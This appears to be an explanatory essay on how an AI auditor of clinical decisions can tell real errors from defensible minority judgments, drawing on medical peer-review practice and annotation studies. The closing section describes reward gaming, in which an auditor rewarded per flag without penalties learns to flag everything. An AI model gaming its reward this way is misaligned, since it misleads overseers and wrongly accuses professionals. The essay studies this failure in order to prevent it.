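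Failing to stop a suspected problem can do great harm. In 1966 senior doctors at National Women's Hospital in Auckland approved a proposal by the gynaecologist Herbert Green to follow some women with carcinoma in situ, a patch of abnormal cells on the cervix, without removing all of the abnormal tissue. Green doubted that the condition usually turned into cancer. Two colleagues, Bill McIndoe and Jock McLean, came to believe that women were developing cancer as a result and raised the alarm inside the hospital. Senior staff deferred to Green's clinical judgment, and the practice continued for years. It became a public scandal only after McIndoe, McLean and two others published the results in 1984 and a magazine took up the story in 1987.

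A judicial inquiry led by Silvia Cartwright concluded in 1988 that the hospital had failed to respond properly to the warnings. McCredie and colleagues (2008) later found that about 31% of the women who had only a small biopsy developed invasive cancer within 30 years, compared with 0.7% of those who received adequate treatment. The historian Linda Bryder (2009) has defended Green, arguing that specialists in other countries also disagreed about how aggressively to treat the condition.

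In 1966, a reviewer might reasonably have called Green's view a defensible minority judgment, like the early monitoring of prostate cancer. Once his colleagues had seen cancers develop, the view was much harder to defend. Allowing a minority practice therefore requires somebody to follow the patients, tell them what is uncertain, and stop if the results are bad.

### Whether to lean towards flagging or silence

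Some people want an auditor to flag possible errors even when it is unsure. They argue that a patient usually can't see a doctor's mistake, while a doctor who is falsely accused can at least respond. They can also point out that people often ignore good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the American public and US Army cadets at West Point both rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. If an auditor reports only its most certain findings, people may ignore some of those too.

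The argument for silence draws on the English jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If C is ten times B, the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. The argument is stronger for an AI auditor, because one false belief about good practice can lead it to make the same accusation against thousands of doctors, and several AI reviewers may share that belief.

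Blackstone was writing about punishment, though, and his ratio fits a report to a regulator much better than a private question. In medicine, the ten missed errors can also harm people. If an AI reviewer had to be 91% sure of an error before asking a doctor about a missing test result, doctors would avoid a minor annoyance, but some patients would be left with an untreated disease.

An AI reviewer's silence can also mislead. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an AI system that withheld its diagnosis when it was unsure. On cases the AI would have got wrong, clinicians were right 63% of the time working alone, 53% when they saw the wrong prediction, and 62% when it was withheld. But clinicians missed more cases of disease when the system withheld its prediction, perhaps because they took its silence as reassurance. An auditor should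 therefore not give a decision it doubts the same mark as one it has checked and found sound.

Amoei and colleagues suggest that when a doctor and the model disagree, the case should go to an independent second clinician, without presuming that either is right. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the doctor is wrong in 80 and only the model is wrong in 60. If all 140 of these cases led to a disagreement, the doctor would be wrong in 57% of them, which justifies getting a second opinion but is weak grounds for blaming the doctor.

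The two sides disagree less once they specify what a flag will lead to. The evidence from statcheck and Michigan supports a low threshold for private questions and a high one for anything that goes on record or leads to punishment. The hospital should also keep unanswered questions out of the doctor's personnel file, because filing them would put them on record.

Even private questions need a limit, because doctors who get too many will stop reading them. At ten minutes each, the 135 questions from 1,000 decisions would take 22.5 hours, or about 34 minutes for each real error found. That is little time to spend catching a missed cancer but a lot to spend catching a missing signature, so the auditor should require a much higher probability of error before it asks about trivial matters.

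## Criteria for classifying a flag

An auditor should decide how to word a flag and who should read it based on what it has established. For example, a wrong dose should be worded differently from an unusual choice of treatment and sent to different readers. The procedure proposed below for telling such cases apart draws on the legal tests, the studies of expert disagreement and the precautions against hindsight, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

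### Scales that reviewers already use

Radiologists grade one another through RADPEER, a programme of the American College of Radiology (ACR) in which a second radiologist rereads an image and scores the first radiologist's report. In ACR's *Radpeer Data Dictionary*, a score of 1 means that the second radiologist agrees, a 2 means an "understandable miss", and a 3 means a finding that a radiologist should make most of the time. A letter after the number records whether the difference is likely to be significant, so a miss with serious consequences can still be scored as understandable.

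Radiologists often disagree about which score to give. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012), 21 specialists scored the same 25 cases with a kappa of only 0.11. Grouping the scores by whether they would lead to further review raised kappa to 0.20. In 20 of the cases, the specialists disagreed about whether there was any discrepancy. The cases came from a file of known discrepancies, so they were harder than everyday images, but an auditor's flags will also tend to concern disputable cases.

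The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American military veterans, grades care on three levels, defined in its *Peer Review for Quality Management* (2018). Care is at Level 1 if most experienced and competent clinicians would have done much the same, and at Level 2 if they might have acted differently but the care was within the standard. It is at Level 3 if "most experienced and competent clinicians would have managed" the case differently.

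Level 3, read literally, includes defensible minority judgments. Most American urologists would have treated urologist A's patient in 2012, so A could get the worst grade for a choice that a substantial minority of urologists also made. An experienced reviewer would probably still assign Level 2, but an AI auditor might apply the definition as written.

Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by rating each decision as acceptable, suboptimal but defensible, or unacceptable, and rating its potential harm separately. A needless test can be unacceptable but nearly harmless, and a defensible treatment can still be risky. But their AI judge rated only 6 of 2,735 hospital decisions fully acceptable, and its agreement with physicians on which decisions were unacceptable had a kappa of 0.28. Better definitions evidently don't help much if the reviewer still classifies cases by general impression.

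Patient safety specialists use another set of categories, called "just culture", to decide how to treat staff after something goes wrong. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), the engineer and lawyer David Marx distinguishes human error, which is inadvertent, from at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour. At-risk behaviour means taking a shortcut that seems justified but increases the danger, such as a nurse not checking the identity of a patient they already know. Reckless behaviour means choosing to endanger others. Marx thinks a hospital should respond to a reckless choice the same way whether or not it hurt anyone.

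NHS England's *Being fair tool*, a 2025 guide for hospital managers, starts with a "substitution test". Managers ask whether colleagues with similar experience and qualifications would have acted the same way in similar circumstances. If so, the hospital keeps looking for faults in its own systems, unless it suspects recklessness, wilful neglect or malice. If colleagues would have acted differently, managers then check, among other things, whether the person had the relevant training, whether the protocol was workable and whether illness played a part.

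These categories explain why somebody acted and what the hospital should do about it. They can't show whether a treatment decision was an error, and NHS England does not want managers to use its tool routinely. A hospital should therefore use them only after it has confirmed an error.

### The steps and the classes

The proposed procedure has nine steps:

1. State exactly what the professional is supposed to have done wrong, and whether it was a false statement, a slip or a poor judgment.
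2. Rebuild the decision-time record.
3. Check every fact on which the flag depends.
4. Search for a competent body of the profession that supported the choice at that date.
5. Test whether its reasons hold together and deal with the risks known at the time.
6. If the choice depended on the client's preferences, check what the professional told the client.
7. Check that the professional carried out the method as its own supporters require.
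8. Ask the professional for reasons.
9. Assign a class, and a probability that the flag points to a real error.

Many flags don't need every step. If a doctor mistyped 5 milligrams as 50, the auditor doesn't need to look for a school of thought that supports the higher dose. If the fact check shows that the doctor typed 5 after all, the auditor drops the flag without classifying it. If a patient may still be in danger, the auditor should alert the treating doctor immediately and classify the flag later.

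The flags that remain fall into five classes.

| Class | Example of wording | Who sees the flag | What would change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual or execution error | "The plan called for a blood test by 1 June. We found no order, no result and no reason for leaving it out." | The professional, then the manager responsible for the work | Proof that the test took place, or that the professional left it out on purpose |
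| Judgment below the standard | "Guidance in force on 1 June warned against this drug in kidney failure. The reasons in the file do not address that risk." | The professional, then a panel of specialists in the same field | A competent group that used the drug in such patients and had an answer to the warning |
| Departure with no support found | "Most specialists would have operated. We searched the sources below and found no group that supported waiting. What was the reason?" | The professional and one independent specialist | A credible group of supporters, or a panel's finding that no competent specialist would defend the choice |
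| Defensible disagreement | "Most specialists would have operated, but the studies below supported waiting." | The professional, if the information is useful | Evidence that the supporters' reasons did not apply to this patient, or that the patient never heard of the alternatives |
| Cannot be determined | "The file does not show whether the patient refused the test. What happened?" | Whoever can supply the missing fact | The missing fact |

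The auditor alleges an error only in the first two classes. To put a flag in the second, the auditor needs positive evidence against the choice, such as a warning that the doctor's reasons don't address. Failing to find support for the choice is weaker evidence, because the auditor may have searched badly. Flags based on it therefore have a separate class, and each one states where the auditor looked.

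If the professional left out part of a plan on purpose, the auditor should return to step 1 and assess the omission as a new decision.

Reviewers need the last class because files are often incomplete. VA OIG's *Review of the Peer Review Process at the VA Caribbean Healthcare System* (2026) describes government inspectors' investigation of an anonymous 2025 complaint that hindsight and outcome bias were distorting reviews of doctors' work at a veterans' hospital in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Members of the review committee told the inspectors that they reminded one another to forget the patient's outcome. The inspectors concluded that they couldn't tell whether bias had affected the grades, because they couldn't learn from documents what a reviewer was thinking. An auditor without this class will have to guess in such cases. The hospital should leave flags in this class out of any count of a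 doctor's errors.

A flag should also explain what is wrong in enough detail for someone to act on it. Chen and colleagues tested this on AI systems that had made a mistake while managing a case. The systems corrected 24.8% of the mistakes when they were only told to reconsider, and 73.6% when they were told the problem, the correct action and the reason for it. Doctors may respond differently, but they too can't easily check a flag that gives no reason. New and unrelated dangers also followed the detailed feedback more often (30.2% of cases, compared with 19.7%). A flag should therefore give the date of its evidence, so that nobody follows its advice after the patient's condition has changed.

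### What each urologist did wrong, if anything

The auditor flagged both urologists for "failure to treat", which is too vague to test. The flag against A has to be split into two allegations: that A should have recommended surgery or radiation in 2012, and that A later overlooked signs of the cancer advancing. In B's case, the first allegation is the same, but the second should be that B never ordered the repeat tests.

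The missed tests belong in a single flag. If the plan called for a blood test every six months, B missed about 14 in seven years. The misses probably have one cause, and 14 separate flags would suggest that the doctor had 14 different failings.

The auditor then reviews each allegation on the matching decision-time record, without being told that either cancer spread.

Next, the auditor checks the facts, starting with whether the cancers were low-risk. In their study of the national urology registry, Cooperberg and colleagues defined low risk as a blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) below 10 nanograms per millilitre, a biopsy in the lowest of five grade groups, and a small tumour or one the doctor could not feel. Both patients meet this definition. If A had misread a biopsy report that gave a higher grade, studies of low-risk cancer would not support A's choice. A's file also shows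 that every test was on time and that no result reached the threshold for treatment. Nothing in it supports the allegation that A overlooked signs of an advancing cancer, so the auditor drops that flag.

In B's case, the auditor looks for test results in the hospital's laboratory system as well as in the file, and finds none.

### Support for monitoring in 2012

Until 2010, community urologists in the United States monitored fewer than 10% of their low-risk patients, although academic hospitals had been reporting good results from monitoring for years, according to Cooperberg and colleagues. By 2012 the share was probably between 25% and 40%. Two urologists who recommended monitoring that year had many competent colleagues who did the same. A urologist who recommended it in 2005 would have had far fewer, so the auditor would have had to rely more on the academic studies.

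Later evidence strongly favours monitoring. *Precision Diagnostics in Prostate Cancer* cites a study of 2,155 monitored men in which 1.4% had cancer that spread within ten years and 0.1% died of it. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Active Surveillance for Low-Risk Prostate Cancer* reports that ProtecT, a British trial, found no difference in prostate cancer deaths after 15 years between monitored men and men who had immediate surgery or radiation. In *Clinically Localized Prostate Cancer* (2026), the American Urological Association tells doctors to recommend monitoring as the preferred option for low-risk cancer.

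None of these results existed in 2012, so the auditor should not count them in the urologists' favour. If it did, it would also have to count later trials against doctors whose methods turned out worse than anyone expected.

To test the supporters' reasons, the auditor lists the main dangers known at the time and checks that the supporters had an answer to each. Monitoring had two main dangers. The initial biopsy could miss the most aggressive part of a tumour, or the cancer could become more dangerous later. Supporters answered both with repeat tests, which works as long as the tests are done.

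### What the patients heard and whether the tests took place

The choice between treatment and monitoring depends on what the patient values, so the auditor checks what each urologist told the patient before he agreed. Ursprung, Gutierrez and colleagues (2026), in *European Society of Urogenital Radiology (ESUR) perspectives on the role of prostate MRI*, report that 88% of men recently diagnosed with low-risk cancer in Sweden chose monitoring, compared with 27% of eligible men in the latest German figures. A gap this wide suggests that doctors in the two countries present the options differently, though the men's values may also differ somewhat. The auditor should look for notes of the conversation, because a signed consent form is not enough. Both urologists recorded that they had explained the options and their risks, so both pass.

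The auditor must then compare what each urologist did with what supporters of monitoring require, though supporters disagree about the details. Among the guidelines Ursprung and colleagues list, the European one calls for a PSA test at least every six months and a biopsy every two to three years. The British one relies on scans and reserves repeat biopsies for men whose scans or PSA levels suggest a problem. Gabb and Gnanapragasam (2024) write in *Value of a confirmatory re‐biopsy* that no modern guidance requires an early repeat biopsy, but Australian guidance tells doctors to offer one within 6 to 12 months.

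Doctors also depart from these schedules. In a Spanish registry, only 47% of monitored men with follow-up had a biopsy in the first year, according to *Real World Evidence of Active Surveillance for Prostate Cancer in Spain*.

When supporters disagree like this, the auditor should apply the least demanding version that a competent group accepts. A urologist who skipped one biopsy but kept up the other checks might still meet that standard. B did no tests at all, which none of the schedules listed by Ursprung and colleagues would allow. Those schedules are recent, so the auditor would need to confirm this in guidance from 2012 onward. B's own plan, which the patient agreed to, is also a more direct standard.

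### The professional's right to reply

Veterans' hospitals invite clinicians to respond, in writing or in person, before a review committee settles on a Level 2 or Level 3 grade. Clinicians receive a short summary of the case and the reasons for the provisional grade, but not the reviewer's report. Withholding the report may help reviewers to be frank about a colleague. That reason doesn't apply to an AI auditor, so the hospital should show the professional the whole flag, including the sources and the probability. Otherwise, a doctor can't point out that the auditor misread a page.

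A does not need to reply, because the file already contains answers to both allegations. The auditor writes to B: "The 2012 plan called for repeat blood tests and biopsies. We found no orders or results. Were the tests done elsewhere, or was there a reason for omitting them?" The auditor does not mention the spread of the cancer, because it has no bearing on whether the tests were done.

The hospital should check the doctor's answer as carefully as the auditor's flag. If the doctor says the patient refused, somebody should ask the patient. If the doctor can't remember a reason after several years, that isn't an admission of error, and the auditor should still consider reasons that other competent doctors would give.

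Asking for reasons can feel like an accusation. The VA OIG inspectors at San Juan sent a questionnaire to 218 staff whose work the committee had reviewed, and 65 replied. Of these, 21 thought the process was punitive, and 13 of the 21 had changed how they practised for fear of it. Most of the changes were defensive, such as ordering extra tests or avoiding complex patients. The inspectors found no evidence that anybody had been punished. The answers suggest that calling a review non-punitive doesn't reassure everyone, though there were too few replies for the inspectors to generalise.

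The rules for veterans' hospitals offer some protection by separating learning from discipline. Managers may not use a review meant for learning to change a clinician's job or privileges. If such a review shows that discipline may be necessary, the hospital must stop it and start a different kind of review, in which the new reviewer receives only a summary of the event. A hospital that uses an AI auditor could adopt the same rule, which would also prevent the auditor's initial assessment from deciding a disciplinary case.

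### Classes and probabilities for A and B

For a first estimate of whether B's missed tests were an error, the auditor might imagine 100 files like this one. Suppose that in 75 of them the urologist had no good reason for not ordering the tests. In 10 another clinic did them, in 10 the patient refused, and in 5 the urologist and patient agreed to stop. The probability of an error is then 75%.

B replies that the patient's family doctor was supposed to do the tests. The hospital contacts the family doctor, the local laboratories and the patient, and finds no evidence that the tests were done, that the patient refused them or that anyone agreed to stop them. If these enquiries would have uncovered 21 of the 25 innocent explanations, 4 remain alongside the 75 errors, and the probability of an error rises to 75 out of 79, or 95%.

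| Allegation | Result | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| A should have recommended treatment in 2012 | Defensible disagreement | 2% |
| A overlooked signs of an advancing cancer | Dropped after the fact check | 2% |
| B should have recommended treatment in 2012 | Defensible disagreement | 2% |
| B never ordered the repeat tests | Execution error | 75% before the reply, 95% after it |

These probabilities are invented, and a real auditor would have to show that its estimates match how often it is right. The three estimates of 2% allow for things like a missing page. They are below 5%, the threshold for even a private question in the earlier cost-benefit example, so the hospital does nothing further about A.

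B's misunderstanding with the family doctor explains the error, but it is still an error. It looks like what Marx calls human error. It would have been at-risk behaviour if B had skipped the tests to save time, and reckless behaviour if B had known the danger and ignored it.

The most urgent action is to check B's other monitored patients, because an overdue test may still help them. The clinic should also agree in writing with family doctors about who orders which tests, and set up reminders.

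At 95%, the evidence is strong enough for a note on B's file, if a separate review confirms it. Reporting B to a regulator is harder to justify. In the earlier example, a report did 30 units of good and a note 20, while a false report did 270 units of harm and a false note 20. Adding a report to a note therefore does 10 more units of good if B made the error and 250 more units of harm if not, so the hospital would need to be 96% sure. If it found that B had neglected several other patients, a report would do more good and the threshold would fall.

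The patient also needs to know that he missed his tests. At veterans' hospitals, the hospital's leaders decide whether to formally disclose serious harm, and the inspectors criticised the San Juan committee for making that decision itself. It makes sense for an AI auditor to separate the question of disclosure from the question of fault too, since a patient may be owed an explanation even when no individual was at fault.

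### A trial published the month before

Suppose a trial published on 1 March finds that a common drug doesn't help patients over 80, and a doctor prescribes it to an 85-year-old on 1 April. Reviewers at veterans' hospitals judge care by the guidelines in place at the time, though they can consult research papers when necessary. If the guideline still recommended the drug on 1 April, the prescription is a defensible disagreement, because competent doctors were still prescribing the drug for reasons that had made sense a month earlier. The auditor can still tell the doctor about the trial and ask whether the patient needs to stay on the drug.

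The answer changes if the trial found that the drug was killing patients and the regulator emailed a warning to every prescriber on 5 March. By 1 April, a doctor would need a good reason to ignore the warning, even if nobody had updated the guideline. The auditor would classify the prescription as a judgment below the standard, but only with a probability of perhaps 80%, because the doctor may never have received the email or may have had no safer drug to offer.

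Most cases fall between these two. The verdict then depends on how widely the trial's result was known at the time and how convincing the trial was, since a single small trial may turn out to be wrong.

### A lone innovator

When a surgeon invents an operation, it has no body of supporters yet, so an auditor that searches for one will find none. The auditor should at first classify the operation as a departure with no support found. If it treated the lack of support as proof of an error, it would classify every new treatment as an error at first.

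The auditor can then ask whether competent surgeons would defend trying the operation on this patient under these conditions, even if they would not perform it themselves. They might if the usual treatment had failed, the surgeon had sound reasons to expect a benefit, and the patient knew that nobody had tried it before. They would also want somebody independent to follow the results and stop the operations if patients did badly. If the case meets all of these conditions, the auditor can classify the flag as a defensible disagreement.

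Without them, the judgment falls below the standard, even if the operation later proves successful. Dr Phillips's long record of carotid body operations would not have been enough, because he had no comparison group. Approval from senior colleagues, which Herbert Green had in Auckland, would not have been enough either.

This approach will sometimes discourage a brilliant surgeon who keeps poor records. That seems acceptable, because nobody else can learn from an innovation if the surgeon doesn't record its results.

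### A common practice that evidence contradicts

Marx estimated in 2007 that doctors on their rounds followed official hand-cleaning standards only about half the time. Colleagues tolerated this, though they would have been appalled by a surgeon who did not scrub before an operation. An auditor that only counted how often doctors cleaned their hands would conclude that skipping it was an accepted practice.

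But the procedure requires a competent group that supports a practice and can give reasons for it. Many doctors skipped hand hygiene, but hardly any would have argued that this was safe. Skipping it without a good reason, such as an emergency, is therefore below the standard, however common it is.

When a shortcut is common among staff, the hospital should usually treat it as its own problem first. Under NHS England's substitution test, if colleagues would have done the same, reviewers look at the system, such as whether there are enough sinks for handwashing and whether anyone objects when a colleague skips it. Marx adds that a hospital can declare a shortcut unacceptable, but only if it then enforces the rule. After that, it is fair to flag an individual who keeps ignoring the rule.

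Prostate cancer monitoring is a harder case. Cooperberg and colleagues write that follow-up with PSA tests alone, without repeat biopsies, is not adequate surveillance but is very common in community practice. Some urologists who omit the biopsies may have a good reason, such as a frail patient who would not benefit from a cure. Others may have let the biopsies lapse. If an AI auditor found that 40 of a clinic's 60 monitored patients had never had a second biopsy, it should report the pattern to the clinic and ask about each patient instead of alleging 40 errors.

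### Whether the criteria shelter bad customs

Critics of the Bolam test would object that these criteria, like the test, let a profession excuse its own mistakes. This is only partly true, because the criteria don't protect a custom that nobody can defend, as in the hand hygiene case. But they can protect a mistaken custom that has sincere and respected defenders. An auditor following this procedure in 1936 would have classified most tonsil operations on children as defensible, because eminent surgeons supported them.

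That verdict would have been fair to the surgeons but would not have helped the children. The auditor could have reduced the damage by also reporting, without accusing anyone, that no randomized trial had tested the operation. Hospitals and professional bodies could then have organized a trial.

A hospital can also watch for signs that reviews have become too lenient. Leaders of veterans' hospitals are supposed to look more closely if nearly all cases get Level 1, if none get Level 3, or if the committee mostly changes grades in the clinician's favour. Committees must recheck at least ten Level 1 cases every quarter, or all of them if there are fewer than ten. The same checks would work for an AI auditor that classified almost everything as a defensible disagreement.

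### Whether an AI model can recognise a minority school

AI models learn mostly from what most professionals write, so they may fail to recognise that a respectable minority exists. Chen and colleagues did not test this, but Liu and colleagues' review of tumour boards gives some reason for concern. They report that AI systems performed poorly on rare sarcomas, which seldom appeared in their training data. When good evidence supported several treatments, the systems typically chose one without explaining why.

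An auditor that overlooks a competent group of professionals who support a choice can easily make a false accusation. Suppose that 60 of 100 unusual choices have such support, and that the auditor finds it in 80% of those cases. It will find no support for 52 choices, the 40 that have none and 12 that do, so a choice with no support found actually lacks it 77% of the time (40 of 52). If the auditor finds support in only half of the cases where it exists, that falls to 57% (40 of 70). The auditor can estimate how often its searches miss support by running them on choices already known to have had it.

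Searching dated documents should work better than relying on the model's memory. Liu and colleagues report that systems that looked up documents before answering did better than models that did not, though success meant agreement with a tumour board. The search should extend beyond the auditor's own country. The European guideline rules out monitoring for men whose biopsies fall in the third of five grade groups, but British guidance allows doctors to consider it for some of them. An auditor that searched only the European guideline would wrongly report that no competent group supported the British practice.

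The professional is often the best source. A doctor who belongs to a small school of thought usually knows its main papers and who else follows it, which is a strong reason to ask the doctor before calling the choice an error. The auditor still has to read those papers, because a doctor can cite a study that doesn't support the claim.

### Who decides who is competent

Every version of this test depends on someone's judgment of who counts as a competent practitioner. For routine cases, formal qualifications are usually enough to decide this. The Veterans Health Administration defines a peer as someone with comparable education, training, experience, licence or scope of practice, and a committee has to postpone a case if no suitable peer can attend.

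Qualifications are weaker evidence when a whole group's practice is in dispute. A chain of clinics might employ fully licensed doctors who all sell the same useless infusion. But if the majority dismisses anyone who disagrees with it as incompetent, no minority judgment can ever be defensible. To avoid both problems, the hospital should judge a group by evidence other than the disputed practice, such as whether its members treat such patients competently in other respects, publish their failures as well as their successes, and answer serious criticism.

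A majority vote, which the San Juan committee uses to set its final grades, can reject a defensible choice if panel members vote on what they would have done themselves. If ten qualified specialists review an unusual choice and three would defend it with sound reasons, the doctor loses seven to three. The panel should instead vote on whether a competent specialist could have made the choice, and record the reasons on both sides. Three independent specialists with good reasons are strong evidence of a defensible minority judgment, even if the other seven remain unconvinced. A single supporter is weaker evidence, and the panel would have to rely more on the quality of that person's reasons.

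A small panel's answer may depend on who sits on it. When Chen and colleagues asked ten people with clinical backgrounds whether each of 50 errors by AI systems could cause moderate or severe harm, the ten agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.16). In the main study, senior physicians settled the widest disagreements, but the single label they produced could not be proved right that way. A hospital should therefore give the doctor the panel members' names, disclose how the panel split, and let the doctor object to any member with a personal or financial stake in the dispute.

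## Training and testing an auditor to make the distinction

An AI auditor can learn to tell an error from a defensible disagreement only if its training examples are labeled to show which is which. Many datasets lack this information because they keep only one label per case, usually the one most experts chose. A model trained on such labels learns to predict the majority's choice, but not whether the experts who disagreed had a good reason or had misread the file.

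### Asking annotators to defend their labels

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for separating annotators' mistakes from their legitimate disagreements. The method uses a simple language task in which an annotator reads two sentences, assumes the first is true, and decides whether the second must be true, must be false or could be either.

The method has three steps:

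1. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. They could give a pair more than one label. This produced 1,933 labels with reasons.
2. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the reasons for each pair, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. They made 7,732 judgments, including judgments of their own reasons.
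3. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it.

In one pair, the first sentence said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second said that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered "could be either", because the first sentence gives no maximum price. A third answered "must be false", because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, but rejected this reason on rereading it. The fourth answered "must be true" and also withdrew that answer, which left only "could be either".

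The rule is strict. It counted the label "must be false" as an error because the annotator who gave it had dropped it, even though two of the four annotators had accepted the reason for it. The rule can also fail in the other direction, by accepting a bad label that its author stubbornly defends.

Annotators stood by 89% of their reasons. Counting each different label once per pair, there were 878 labels before the second round and 749 after it, so 129 were errors. The pairs still had 1.5 acceptable labels on average, so much of the disagreement was legitimate.

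Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4 could find the 129 errors. It read the reasons and ranked all 878 labels by how likely they were to be wrong. Of its top 100, 46 were errors, compared with about 15 for a random ranking and 47 for a ranking based on the other annotators' judgments. Ranking the labels by how few of 100 crowd workers had chosen them put only 35 errors in the top 100.

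At least 43 of GPT-4's 54 wrong picks were valid labels for sentences that had more than one valid label. So GPT-4 was mostly mistaking disagreement for error, even though it could read the reasons.

A hospital could use the same method to build a reference standard. Specialists would judge a doctor's decision and give reasons, then reread everyone's reasons a month later and withdraw any of their own that they no longer accepted. Asking the doctor under review to do this would be less useful, because the doctor may defend any decision for fear of punishment, or disown a sound one after learning that the patient died.

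*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) tried to replace the human annotators with four models, which wrote reasons for every possible label and then scored them. The models found a reason for nearly every label, while the annotators had defended fewer than two labels per pair. Most of the models also gave a reason a high score when they saw it alone but a lower one beside competing reasons. An auditor should therefore compare the reasons for and against a decision instead of asking whether a single reason sounds plausible.

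Zuo and colleagues also removed the model-identified errors from the training data of two small language models. On one measure, the small models then predicted the crowd's labels better than when the researchers removed the human-identified errors instead. On another measure, which compares the full spread of labels, the small models did slightly worse in most cases than when nothing was removed. Zuo and colleagues warn that their method could marginalise minority perspectives, which is the main danger for an auditor.

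Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same dataset to separate the causes of a wrong label. In the simplest version of their model, a label is the sum of four parts:

label = true answer + difficulty of the case + annotator's habits + momentary slip

A hospital needs some specialists to review the same file twice so that it can tell a habit, such as always disapproving of monitoring, from a slip, such as disapproving only at the end of a long shift. Chew and colleagues also describe a version in which each annotator can have a different true answer. That version is better suited to a choice between two respectable treatments, but it would handle a miscalculated dose poorly.

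### Majority votes, label distributions and adjudication

Suppose ten specialists read each of three files and say whether a competent colleague could have made the decision.

| File | Could not | Could | Why the minority said "could" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | They use a method that published studies support |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | They misread the dose |

A majority vote labels all three decisions as errors. Keeping the full distribution of votes separates file 1 from the other two, but files 2 and 3 still look the same. Somebody has to read the reasons, a step called adjudication, to see that the decision in file 2 is defensible and the one in file 3 is not.

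Adjudication can greatly change how good an auditor looks. For *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected chatbots' answers to medical questions and asked medical professionals, students and AI researchers to look for factual errors. The annotators were unanimous on 77% of the 1,741 sections that contained factual claims, but they all found an error in only six. GPT-5 had a precision of 2% when scored against the unanimous labels.

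Cecil and Freedman then asked medical experts to adjudicate the sections on which the annotators had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. Judged against the new labels, 90% of the same GPT-5 flags were correct. Most of its apparent false alarms had been real errors that the annotators missed. A single annotator found only 21% of the errors marked in the new labels.

The 90% is probably too high. The experts read GPT-5's comments before making their final decision, and a confident comment could have persuaded them. GPT-5's flags also helped determine which sections they saw. When Cecil and Freedman ran the same model again without adjudicating its new flags, both precision and recall were lower.

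Two medical experts adjudicating the same section also disagreed 19% of the time, and pairs of professional fact-checkers disagreed 33% of the time. A hospital that keeps only the adjudicator's verdict would have no record of such disagreements.

Chen and colleagues combined voting with adjudication in their audit of clinical AI systems. Three reviewers rated each decision on the scale from acceptable to unacceptable, and the middle rating became the label. A senior physician chose the label instead if the ratings spanned the whole scale, if the reviewers disagreed widely about potential harm, or if a reviewer disputed a critical treatment. Senior physicians also reviewed a random tenth of the other decisions to check that the rule was sending them the right cases.

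Using the middle of three reviewers' ratings saves senior physicians' time, but it could mislabel some minority judgments. If two reviewers call a decision unacceptable and the third calls it defensible, the middle rating is unacceptable, and the case may never reach a senior physician. To train an auditor, a hospital should send every such split to adjudication and ask whether the third reviewer's reason is sound.

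The hospital should then keep the votes, the reasons and the final class, and train the auditor to predict all three. An auditor trained only on the class could report that monitoring was defensible in 2012, but not that most urologists would have operated or why the others wouldn't have.

### Breaking a criticism into premises

A criticism often rests on several claims, or premises, and one false premise can undermine it. In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) built a system that lists these premises so that each can be checked. A language model rewrites a reviewer's criticism as premises and a conclusion, including premises the reviewer left unstated. A logic program tests whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, or if the rewritten version distorts the original, the model rewrites the criticism again.

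Fifteen graduate students used this system to check reviews of 40 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. They found that 15.2% of the weaknesses reviewers listed were incorrect or had a false premise, and that the paper already answered 26.4% of the reviewers' questions.

Eight language models then reproduced the students' judgments only moderately well, with kappas of about 0.3 to 0.4. Ryu and colleagues found that checking premises separately helped a lot. For criticisms that came with reasons, GPT-5's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1, was 0.22 when it judged each criticism as a whole and 0.48 when it judged the premises. The models did worst on criticisms that gave no reasons. About a third of the disagreements over these arose because the criticism expressed a value judgment or gave nothing to check.

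*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) made the method cheaper. One model writes out a criticism's premises without reading the paper, a second, much cheaper model checks each premise against the paper, and the lowest-scoring premise determines the criticism's score. The system was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 at roughly half the cost, but neither was very accurate. Given one correct and one incorrect criticism, GPT-5.5 rated the correct one as more likely to be true 63% to 68% of the time, depending on the field, compared with 50% for guessing.

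Song and colleagues excluded errors of judgment, such as whether a concern matters. But listing premises can help with those too, because it exposes the standard that a reviewer has assumed. The flag against urologist A for recommending monitoring has three premises:

1. The patient had low-risk prostate cancer in 2012.
2. The urologist recommended monitoring instead of treatment.
3. No competent urologist would have recommended monitoring for such a patient in 2012.

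The file confirms the first two. The third is false, but the auditor never stated it, and nothing in the file contradicts it. GPT-5.2's criticism of the CERN paper had the same structure, with an unstated premise about what particle physicists have to publish. An auditor should therefore write out the professional standard behind each flag and look for evidence of it outside the file.

### Rewards that teach a model to over-flag

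Developers often train a model by rewarding good answers. If an auditor earns a point for each error it finds and loses nothing for a false accusation, it scores highest by flagging everything. Even a flag with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, while not flagging earns nothing.

OpenAI faced a milder form of this problem when it trained CriticGPT, a model meant to find bugs in computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then ranked different critiques of it. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the second model scored highly. CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors did.

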